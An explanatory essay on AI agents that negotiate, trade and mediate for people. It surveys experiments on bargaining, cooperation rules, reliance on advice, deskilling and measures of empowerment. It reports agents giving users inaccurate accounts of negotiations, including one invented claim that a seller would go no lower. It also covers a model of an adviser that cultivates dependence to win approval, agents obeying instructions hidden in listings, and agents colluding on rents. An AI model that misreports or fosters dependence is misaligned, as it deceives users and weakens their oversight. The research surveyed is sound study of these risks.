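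One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste well from a short interview, but he had no chance to refuse the purchase. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way, without human involvement.

### Naming a price and setting a tone

Some participants wanted their agents to be kind to colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later identified from the interviews which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold or on what they paid as buyers. They sold items for about $6 more each, but nearly all of this came from their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher than other people's.

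The agents followed instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy, and the agent played one in sale after sale, but the tone had no detectable effect on prices. A stated price, by contrast, gave the agent a starting figure, and a minimum gave it a lower limit.

This is consistent with *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI agents could accurately work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A user who chooses the opening price may therefore influence the result more than one who describes a strategy. Project Deal cannot prove this because asking prices were not assigned at random, and a seller who asks for $26 more may own a better bicycle.

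The experiment also does not rule out an effect of negotiating style, because a real effect may be too small to reach statistical significance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but Anthropic's figures imply a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction. The data would also fit a saving of $3, which is more than the $2.45 that the better model saved. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of selling an item by an estimated 5.2 percentage points and the better model changed it by 6.6, but neither effect was statistically significant. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents and were trading with colleagues.

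Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), found nearly the opposite. Participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota, both as buyer and as seller. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus based on how much their agents won. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in results, and better models did not make much difference.

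The car experiment gave people a much better way to steer their agents. They wrote the whole strategy themselves and could test it in simulated negotiations without limit, whereas the office workers only made a few remarks in a short interview. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. They too found that the principles of human negotiation remained crucial when both sides were AI agents.

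But instructions can matter a great deal without giving people control, because an agent can follow poor instructions perfectly and still not get its user what she wants. Everyone in the car experiment wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible, so differences in the results reflected how well people wrote instructions more than what they wanted. Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency". People's gender and personality helped predict the results even though the agents had no information about either, and results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly.

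### Staying involved

Users can also steer an agent while it bargains. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight AI models. In some, the agent received a full description of what its user wanted and bargained alone. In others, it had to ask the user what she wanted and get her consent to the final deal. Another AI model played the user.

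Agents with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% if the user gave substantive answers only at the start, and there was no gain if she replied to everything with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Involved users' agents also held out longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9.

Much of this gain came at the other side's expense. It was largest in two games about agreeing on a price or splitting $100, where one side can gain only what the other loses and only one side had a user. In two games where the agents divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit by giving up what they valued less, an involved user made no significant difference. The advantage would probably shrink if everybody supervised their agents.

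Supervision also depended on what the agent reported, because users could not see the messages between the agents. In 13% of negotiations, the agent gave its user an account that did not match those messages or left out an important alternative. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Agents with a user were also more likely to present the user's flexible wishes to the other side as fixed demands, doing so in 17% of negotiations compared with 3% for agents working alone. Neither behavior improved the user's results much.

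A user who signs off on the final deal is then in much the same position as Niu's emperors. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported in 46% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in only 1.3%, so developers can evidently reduce misreporting a lot. A user would still need to know whether her agent was one that often misreports, or be able to read the messages herself.

People like to make the final decision themselves, even when doing so may cost them money. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players swapped coloured chips, and the experimenters set how much the chips were worth to each player. Each person played once with an AI advisor whose suggestions they could change, once with a coach that commented on their own plan, and once with a delegate that could take their turn and that they could not overrule. The same model powered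 all three.

Groups with access to delegates captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study. This advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for tests of several kinds of help. Groups with advisors did no better than those without AI. Even so, 44% of people said they would choose the advisor if they played again, while 19% said they would choose the delegate.

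The delegates seem to have done better partly because nobody could edit their offers. They proposed large, uneven swaps that left both sides better off. People tended to make cautious one-for-one chip trades and often changed or ignored the advisor's bolder suggestions. Players who did not use the delegate may also have benefited from receiving better offers, though the evidence for this is weak.

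The chip-bargaining experiment is a poor guide to how much people should delegate outside the laboratory, because the experimenters had fixed the value of every chip and a player's edits could give the agent almost no information about what she wanted. When someone is looking for a flat or a job, her edits may show the agent that it has misjudged what she wants.

### Agents that give opinions

A bargaining agent at least has a price to aim for, whereas a delegate in a political discussion has to express what its user thinks, often on a subject the user has never mentioned to it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

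An agent on Habermolt interviews its user and keeps notes on her views in a free-text memory. At intervals she can set, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are good enough to represent her. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements for the group's consensus, and may add a statement of its own. The website then picks a winner using the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine. If a user asks to take part in a particular discussion, the agent interviews her about the topic first. Otherwise, it can take part without her knowing that the discussion exists.

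Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions that agents wrote for users within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make her agent's opinions more distinctive. The paper does not report how often the opinions matched what users really thought.

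Similarity is an indirect measure of accuracy, since users may have agreed with each other. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who asked for one may have held more unusual views. But so many identical openings suggest that the AI model was supplying much of the content. If so, a user with different views would have had much the same opinion submitted in her name. The discussion would then seem to have many participants, though few of them influenced it.

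Users can correct almost everything the agent does. They can edit its memory, rewrite or withdraw an opinion, and change a ranking, after which the website recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user one recent action that another AI model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have checked it.

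Correcting the memory affects only what the agent does next. The user must still find and change each opinion it has already submitted on similar subjects, so the more an agent does for her, the more she may have to correct. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the memory into separate entries that users can trace to the opinions they shaped. The website currently treats a revised opinion the same way whether the agent got it wrong or the user changed her mind, and they want it to ask users which happened.

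### When every side has an agent

Optimists about Coasean bargaining expect agents to find most of the worthwhile deals that people now miss. In experiments, agents come close to doing so only when someone has already given them suitable rules.

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. An agent that has apples and wants a chicken must find a partner who has a chicken and wants apples, or arrange a chain of swaps. Small groups managed this, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. A central planner helped only slightly.

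Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either. The agents never used the IOUs as money, although they recognised in conversation that this would be smart. When the experimenters set up an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%. The exchange also involved far less work, because each agent dealt with one hub instead of searching for a partner among all the others. Prices did not move in the run with eight agents, so the experiment is better evidence that an exchange can match people with goods than that agents can discover what the goods are worth.

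In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, where agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish, at the lowest price, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. When the experimenters gave each agent the three businesses that suited its customer best, the strongest models came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, though the leading models still beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant that served the dish.

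Giving agents more choice did not help the customers they shopped for. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the benefit to customers fell by about 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search found. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices. Some models also fell for fake credentials, or for instructions that a business had hidden in its description, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all such tricks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well shop more carefully.

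The search tool thus strongly influenced what customers got. Agents did best when somebody else had narrowed the choice to three good options, which is a helpful use of agenda control. If a platform sold those three slots instead, an agent that takes the first acceptable offer would do little to protect its user.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Buyers and sellers usually both want a deal, but members of a group are often tempted to free-ride. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets 3. Each player therefore earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

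*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on this game and three related ones, telling each model to earn as many points as it could for itself. Without any special rules, the recent models nearly always refused to cooperate. The researchers then tried several ways of changing the incentives, and also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to whichever models earned the most. In the table, 0% means everyone refuses and 100% means everyone cooperates.

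| Rule | How it works | Gains achieved with an equal mix of models | Gains after users move to better-scoring models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agents choose once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Agents meet new partners and see their record | 23% to 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator choose for them | 70% | 100% |
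| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma with a single clause requiring anyone who refuses to cooperate to give the other player 2 points. If only one player refuses, that player ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the other gets 2 instead of 0. Each player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for refusing, whatever the other does.

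A mediator can do the same without payments. Suppose it promises to cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their choice, and to refuse to cooperate on behalf of a player who does so alone. A player who hands over her choice then can't be exploited, because she never does worse than if she had refused to cooperate. In the experiment, the agents drafted the contracts and the mediators' plans and voted on which to use. Everyone knew the mediator's whole plan in advance, so the mediator had no more discretion than software that collects pledges on agreed terms.

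In theory, selfish players can sustain cooperation under all these rules, if reputation includes enough of each partner's history. The rules do not guarantee cooperation, because it is also stable for everyone to refuse to cooperate. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the rules' results differed so much in practice because some rules are easier for an agent to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas an agent that sees a partner's record has to interpret it, and showing agents more of the record made the results worse. Tewolde adds that the experiments tested only one or two versions of each rule, so a better reputation system might do well.

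Even under contracts, agents did not share the gains evenly. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without its reasoning mode averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. The group got most of the available gains, but a user's share depended heavily on which model bargained for her, as in the office market.

The games also enforced every contract automatically. Real groups would need somebody to hold the money and check what each member had done, and that job would give its holder some power. The games included nobody outside the group, either. Tewolde warns that the same rules could help agents collude. Two landlords' agents that signed a contract to keep rents high would score very well on cooperation, even though their tenants would be paying more.

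## Can a group still refuse, correct or replace the mediator?

Owners who dislike what a mediator or delegate has done can in principle vote the plan down, send it back or hire another provider. Krier relies on this freedom when he says residents could switch agents. Sceptics answer that the longer people depend on a system, the less they use this freedom, and that they may eventually become unable to use it.

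### An adviser that can only talk

Some AI safety researchers have proposed keeping a powerful AI system safe by letting it only answer questions, since people can always ignore an answer. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tests this idea with a mathematical model. A person faces a series of decisions, and an adviser sends her a message before each one. Her reliance, e, is the share of her decisions that follow the advice without separate judgement. In the rest, she does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

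e(t+1) = (1 − d) × e(t) + h × (1 − e(t))

d is decay, the share of her reliance that fades each round, and h is how strongly the message builds reliance. A flattering message might have a high h. The last term shrinks as reliance grows, because the adviser can take over only the decisions she still makes herself.

Suppose the treasurer of a residents' association starts with no reliance, and that h is 0.1 and d is 0.05. After one round her reliance is 0.1. After two it is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.185. It keeps rising by less each round towards two-thirds, where each round's gain equals the decay. Reliance also falls slowly. If the adviser stopped building it after ten rounds, when it had reached 0.54, it would still be 0.32 after another ten.

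### What the treasurer can still secure

Guaranteed value is what a person can still secure by her own choices, however the adviser behaves. Oberman calculates it as a worst case, in which the person chooses the best plan for the decisions she still makes herself and the adviser then sends the messages that harm her most.

Suppose that each month the treasurer can either compare several quotes, which is worth 1 to her, or renew the old contractor, which is worth 0. On her own, she would always compare quotes. With an adviser that always recommends renewal, she renews in a share e of the months, so she can count on an average of only 1 − e.

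| Rounds of advice | Reliance | Guaranteed value per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.815 |
| 5 | 37.1% | 0.629 |
| 10 | 53.5% | 0.465 |
| 20 | 64.1% | 0.359 |

The guarantee falls even if the adviser gives her good advice. An adviser that always told her to compare quotes would leave her with the full value every month. But after twenty rounds she could count on only 0.359 if it changed its advice, so she would have a good outcome without much control over it.

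To prove that guaranteed value never rises with reliance, Oberman has to assume that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including what she already plans to do. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less. If she follows half of its advice, for example, it can produce the same results as if she followed 30%, by telling her to carry on as planned two-fifths of the time. More reliance therefore cannot raise the value she is guaranteed. Without the assumption, it could. For example, an adviser that could recommend only renewal, but wanted her to compare quotes, would get less of what it wanted the more she obeyed it. The assumption is realistic for a language model, which can write almost anything.

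Even light reliance on advice can cause large losses when decisions have lasting effects. In Oberman's example, advice redirects 5% of a person's behaviour each round, and she looks about ten rounds ahead. His upper limit on her loss is then half of what she could have had, because one bad decision can worsen the rounds that follow.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman's adviser doesn't want power for its own sake. Its only reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance because a user who already defers to it questions its answers less. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it loses some approval now in return for more later. Building reliance pays if the adviser's patience, meaning the weight it gives to the next round's approval relative to this round's, is greater than

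c / (a × h + c × (1 − d))

where c is the approval it gives up now and a is the extra approval it would get each round from complete reliance.

In Oberman's main example, a is 1, c is 0.1, h is 0.01 and reliance does not decay. The patience threshold for building reliance is then about 0.91, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 is above it. Now suppose the operator resets the relationship at the end of each session. A reliance-building message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1, then adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a fifteen-round session, the gains from the fourteen later rounds total about 0.097, which is less than the adviser loses by sending the message. In a sixteen-round session, they total about 0.102, so the adviser comes out slightly ahead.

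The same adviser with the same reward can therefore behave differently because a session is one round longer, but the difference is small at first. In a sixteen-round session, the adviser does best by sending a single reliance-building message at the start, which raises reliance to 1%. If the operator never reset the relationship, the adviser would send 64 such messages and reliance would reach about 47%, or about 90% with a patience of 0.99.

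### What caps and resets leave unrepaired

In this model, checking the adviser only at launch gives no lasting protection. The person's current reliance on the adviser limits how much any one message can shift her behaviour, so every message passes the check while her reliance grows. Two other safeguards work better, but neither fixes everything.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves |
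| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap on influence, set from outside | Limits how much guaranteed value the person can lose through reliance | The adviser may still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and past harm remains |
| Short memory resets | Remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance | Influence within a session can still be high if the user is trusting from the start, and past harm remains |

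Past harm matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the adviser recommends every month that the treasurer sign a 25-year contract that she cannot cancel. Even if a cap holds her reliance at 10%, there is an 88% chance that she will sign within twenty months. Both safeguards also make the adviser less useful, because a cap limits good advice as well as bad and a reset erases what the adviser has learned about the building.

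The model concerns one person and one adviser, and Oberman has no data on real users. The model also leaves out people who use advice to work out their own plan. For example, a driver whose navigation software tells her to take an exit may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. Oberman has not settled whether such a person's guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows. Reliance in the model grows whether the advice is good or bad, while real people may lose trust in an adviser that makes mistakes.

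### How often people overrule AI systems

The largest recent figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so most of the approvals are probably right.

A better test is whether people notice a bad request. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Boredom, rather than growing trust, could also explain the decline. Anthropic published the figures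 to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

Users are much more critical of the plans Claude Code presents, rejecting 39% of them. A repair budget is more like a plan than a single command, so this is encouraging for groups that use a mediator. It also suggests that a mediator should ask members for a few substantial decisions rather than dozens of small ones, since approving a request is easier than checking it.

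Experience seems to change how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They may have replaced routine checks with watching for trouble, in which case counting approvals alone would make it look as if they had lost control.

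Experiments on AI advice show similarly mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 44% of the time when it was presented one way and 35% when it was presented another, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos. Over three rounds, more of them went straight to the AI assistant without watching the relevant part. But with short videos, people were more likely to check the assistant's answer against the video if the assistant was deceptive (15.7% did) than if it was helpful (7.9%), although most people in both groups did not check.

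In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, because a decline is one possible warning sign that they are losing control. But the rate can also fall because the recommendations have improved. A residents' association could get clearer evidence by occasionally putting a deliberate error in a draft budget and seeing whether anyone objects.

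### Whether people could manage without it

The right to refuse a mediator's plan does little for a group if nobody in it can write another one. Oberman's model assumes that people's unaided ability stays constant, so it understates the loss if that ability fades. A memory reset would lower the treasurer's reliance on the mediator, but it would not restore her knowledge of how to compare quotes.

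The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of examinations done without AI, before and after doctors began using the software routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

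A later Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. Less experienced doctors did better while they had it, and afterwards were no worse than at the start. The trial was also small, and its margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline.

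Laboratory experiments find losses more consistently, though over minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, against 74% for participants who never had the assistant, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. In a second experiment that corrected this, the figures were 71% and 77%.

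How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people asked for help with logic puzzles more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an assistant gave people feedback on how they were using it, and they later performed about as well without AI as people who had never been given it. A mediator could similarly ask owners to set out their own priorities before showing them a draft.

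None of these experiments tested the skills a group needs to run its own affairs, such as chairing a meeting or settling a quarrel over a bill. Groups have one advantage over individuals, which is that a few members can keep a skill for everyone. Forty owners need only two or three who can still draw up a budget, provided the others will listen to them.

### What voting changes

Voting can protect a group from its members' reliance on the mediator, up to a point. Suppose a mediator proposes a plan that all forty owners would reject if they thought about it, and the plan needs 21 votes. Each owner independently follows the mediator without thinking, with a probability equal to her reliance. At 30% reliance, the plan passes about 1 time in 400. At 64%, the level the treasurer reached after twenty rounds, it passes about 95% of the time. The group's chance of rejecting the plan can therefore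 stay high as reliance grows and then drop sharply, while a single owner's chance falls steadily.

The calculation assumes owners lapse independently. But they may all skip the same long document in the same busy week, and a bad plan could then pass at much lower reliance. The protection is also weaker when owners disagree. If twelve owners always approve the mediator's plan, the plan needs only nine of the other 28 votes.

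Each owner also has a reason to leave the checking to her neighbours. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating can make sense for each person yet create a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone's standards of checking decline. Hila expects better communication and institutional norms to help, because they commit people to doing their share. The argument is theoretical, but the owners' association in a block of flats could easily try the remedy by choosing three owners by lot to read each plan in full and report to the rest before the vote.

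### Leaving together

Replacing a mediator is harder than refusing one of its plans. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and systems built into many decisions would be hard to remove. The first reason does not apply to owners who can still vote to end a contract, but the other two may.

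How easily someone can leave depends partly on whether agents from different companies can deal with each other. With open protocols, which are shared technical rules for communication, a resident could switch agents and still reach the same neighbours, shops and contractors, much as she can switch web browsers and visit the same sites. On a closed platform, her agent can deal only with others on that platform, so she loses access to them if she leaves. But the owner of a closed platform can screen out fraudulent agents and compensate users for mistakes, while open protocols require many companies to agree on standards and ways to establish trust.

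Open protocols help much more with delegates than with a shared mediator. An owner can replace her own delegate without asking anybody, but if she alone moves to a better mediator, she has nobody there to reach agreement with. The group can therefore stay with a mediator that most members dislike, as the students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues stayed on platforms they would have preferred not to exist.

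Small differences between people can decide whether a group acts. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose one of forty owners will switch alone, a second will switch once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All forty will switch. If the second owner instead waits for two people to go first, only one person switches, although the owners' wishes have hardly changed.

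Academic journals show what can happen when a group does leave together. A publisher often owns a journal's title, but the journal's reputation depends on editors and board members who can resign. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, studied 57 mass resignations between 2015 and 2026. In the 19 that involved replacing an editor, no owner backed down after the board resigned. But Cumming argues that owners give way before anyone resigns when the threat is credible and they have more to lose than to gain, so a list of resignations would leave out most successful threats.

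In Cumming's model, leaving a journal is risky for board members because a new journal needs enough of them to move at once. If each member expects the others to stay, all of them stay. An organisation that promises in advance to host the new journal removes this risk. Among publisher-owned journals, boards with ties to a scholarly society were 43 percentage points more likely than others to launch or announce a successor, which is consistent with the model but does not prove it.

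Even a united group may lose something valuable by leaving. When 58 of the 62 advisory editors of *Games and Economic Behavior* resigned in 2026, the publisher Elsevier kept the title, the back catalogue and the journal's place on ranking lists. If the owners left a mediator, its operator might similarly keep the record of their past agreements and everything the system had learned about them.

People do not always have to switch at the same time. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) examined users' move from Twitter to Bluesky. Because people could try Bluesky without giving up Twitter, each could decide separately instead of having to coordinate. Owners could likewise keep their mediator while asking a second one to draft a rival plan. But they could not be bound by two budgets at once, so they would eventually have to choose one together.

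An assurance contract suits that final step. Each owner could pledge to move to a named replacement if thirty of the forty sign. Nobody would risk moving alone, and free-riding would be less of a problem than with a roof repair, because an owner who stayed behind would be left with a mediator that hardly anyone used. The owners would do best to agree on the replacement, and on their right to take their records with them, before they sign up with the original mediator. They should also collect the pledges without using the mediator they want to leave.

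## What existing measures report when a mediator stands in between

The evidence on AI mediation so far consists of refusal rates, sale prices and survey ratings, which have no common scale. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have proposed measures that express a person's influence over the world as a single number. In principle, a residents' association could use such a measure to compare its influence before and after hiring a mediator.

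The two leading measures are individual power, which mostly measures whether an outcome matches what people want, and empowerment, which measures whether the outcome would change if they acted differently. Collective control requires both to be true, so either measure can give a good score to an arrangement in which no group would say it was in control.

### Empowerment, or what a person could change

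*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea that having options is valuable even before a person knows which of them she will need. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew, even if they have no bottle to open. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure such options in 2005 and called it empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry, through the world around it, back to its own senses.

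The definition treats the world as a telephone line. A person sends a message by acting and receives it by seeing what happens next. If each of her actions leads to a different result, the line carries a lot of information. If the same thing happens whatever she does, it carries none. In symbols,

empowerment = the largest possible I(A; S)

where A is her action, S is what she later observes, and I is their mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about one from seeing the other. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. "Largest possible" means that the calculation tries every way of choosing actions and keeps the one that sends the most information. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

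If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach. Eight buttons with eight different effects give her 3 bits, while eight buttons that all ring the same bell give her 0.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what she does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that is left. A resident who never votes therefore has as much empowerment as a neighbour who always does. Their goals make no difference either, because the formula does not include them.

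### Individual power, or what a person could get

The missing goals are the main objection that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, raise against using empowerment to guide AI systems. Their own measure starts from a list of goals that a person might have. For each one, it takes the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, which is her goal attainment. Individual power then combines these probabilities:

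individual power = log2 of the sum, over all goals, of (attainment)^z

where z is an exponent greater than 1. The full version also counts a goal for less if she reaches it later, which makes no difference to a single vote.

A person who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of individual power, the same as her empowerment on the panel of eight buttons. The two measures diverge when results are uncertain. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, then with an exponent of 2 the sum is 1 + 1, and she has 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, she can reach any of four goals with probability one half. The sum is then 4 × 1/4, and she has 0 bits. The exponent makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. If her options are unreliable enough, her individual power is negative.

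Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, a person's power should not change if we rename the goals or add one she could never reach. They prove that the exponent must exceed 1 for her power to increase when attainment moves from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one.

An AI system that uses this measure does not need to know what a person wants, but it does need a model of how she would behave if she wanted each thing on the list. This makes the measure less self-contained than empowerment, because a wrong model or a badly chosen list gives a wrong score.

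### How the two measures are related

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that a third quantity lies between the two. Goal revelation is how much an observer who sees what happened learns about which goal the person was pursuing. They proved that

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by her actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

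The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever she got. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right, so the outcome must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits, which rises with individual power. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the outcome cannot contain more information about her goal than her actions transmit. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, including her actual behaviour.

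Suppose a person pursues one of two possible goals and succeeds 90% of the time. The floor is then 0.53 bits. If her failures look the same for both goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because nine times in ten an observer learns which goal she was pursuing.

The inequalities hold in only one direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct one example in which a person has a great deal of empowerment but her behaviour reveals nothing about her goals, and another in which her goals are obvious from the outcome but she never attains them.

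In the first example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and a robot decides which of her controls work. The robot can connect seven switches that nobody has any reason to care about and lock the rooms. She can then flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories over three steps, so her empowerment is 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and open the rooms. She can then enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise her empowerment would choose the switches, although she could then reach none of her goals. The error grows without limit as more switches or steps are added.

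The office worker whose agent haggled in the style of an exasperated cowboy had a mild form of this influence. It affected the agent's tone but had no noticeable effect on its prices.

In the second example, an interface swaps the results for the person with two goals and a 90% success rate, so that pursuing either goal delivers what she would have got by pursuing the other. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal as easily as before, but her chance of achieving it falls from 90% to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only attainment can support a guarantee about the power a person keeps.

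They also ran simulations without either trap, in which every outcome was something the person might want. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which goal revelation made up 85%. In each simulated environment, they chose the best of 50 situations for the person, once by empowerment and once by goal revelation. The two choices matched 57.8% of the time, far more than the 2% expected by chance, but not often enough to treat one measure as a substitute for the other.

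Another of their results quantifies a familiar problem with agendas. Outcomes may fail to reveal a person's goal either because different goals make her behave in the same way or because different behaviour leads to the same outcome. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, outcomes can reveal at most one bit about which goal she had. Similarly, an owner who can only approve or reject a single draft can transmit at most one bit with her vote, however many possible wishes she has.

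### Three residents and four projects

These papers mostly cover a person and a machine, but a mediator stands between several people. The following example, original to this reference, applies both measures to a small group.

Three residents each vote for one of four projects, A, B, C or D, and the contractor starts work only if all three choose the same one. One resident, Ann, votes for the project she wants, and the other two vote at random. Each of them picks Ann's project with probability 1/4, so she gets it with probability 1/16. Otherwise the contractor builds nothing, and nobody learns anything about Ann's vote. If a project is built, it shows which of the four she chose, which is worth 2 bits. Her capacity is therefore 2/16, or 0.125 bits.

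Now suppose the residents hire a mediator that draws one of them by lot and enacts her choice. Ann is drawn a third of the time. When she is not, the neighbour drawn instead has picked the same project a quarter of the time. Ann's chance of getting what she wants is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, or one half, and each of the other three projects has a chance of 1/6. Before Ann's vote is known, the four results are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Once it is known, about 1.79 bits remain, so her capacity is about 0.21 bits.

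A different mediator ignores the votes and always builds project A. Ann is certain to get what she wants if she wants A and has no chance otherwise. Her vote changes nothing, so her capacity is 0.

| Arrangement | Ann's chance of getting the project she wants | Capacity, in bits | Individual power with exponent 2, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mediator | 1/16 for each project | 0.125 | −6 |
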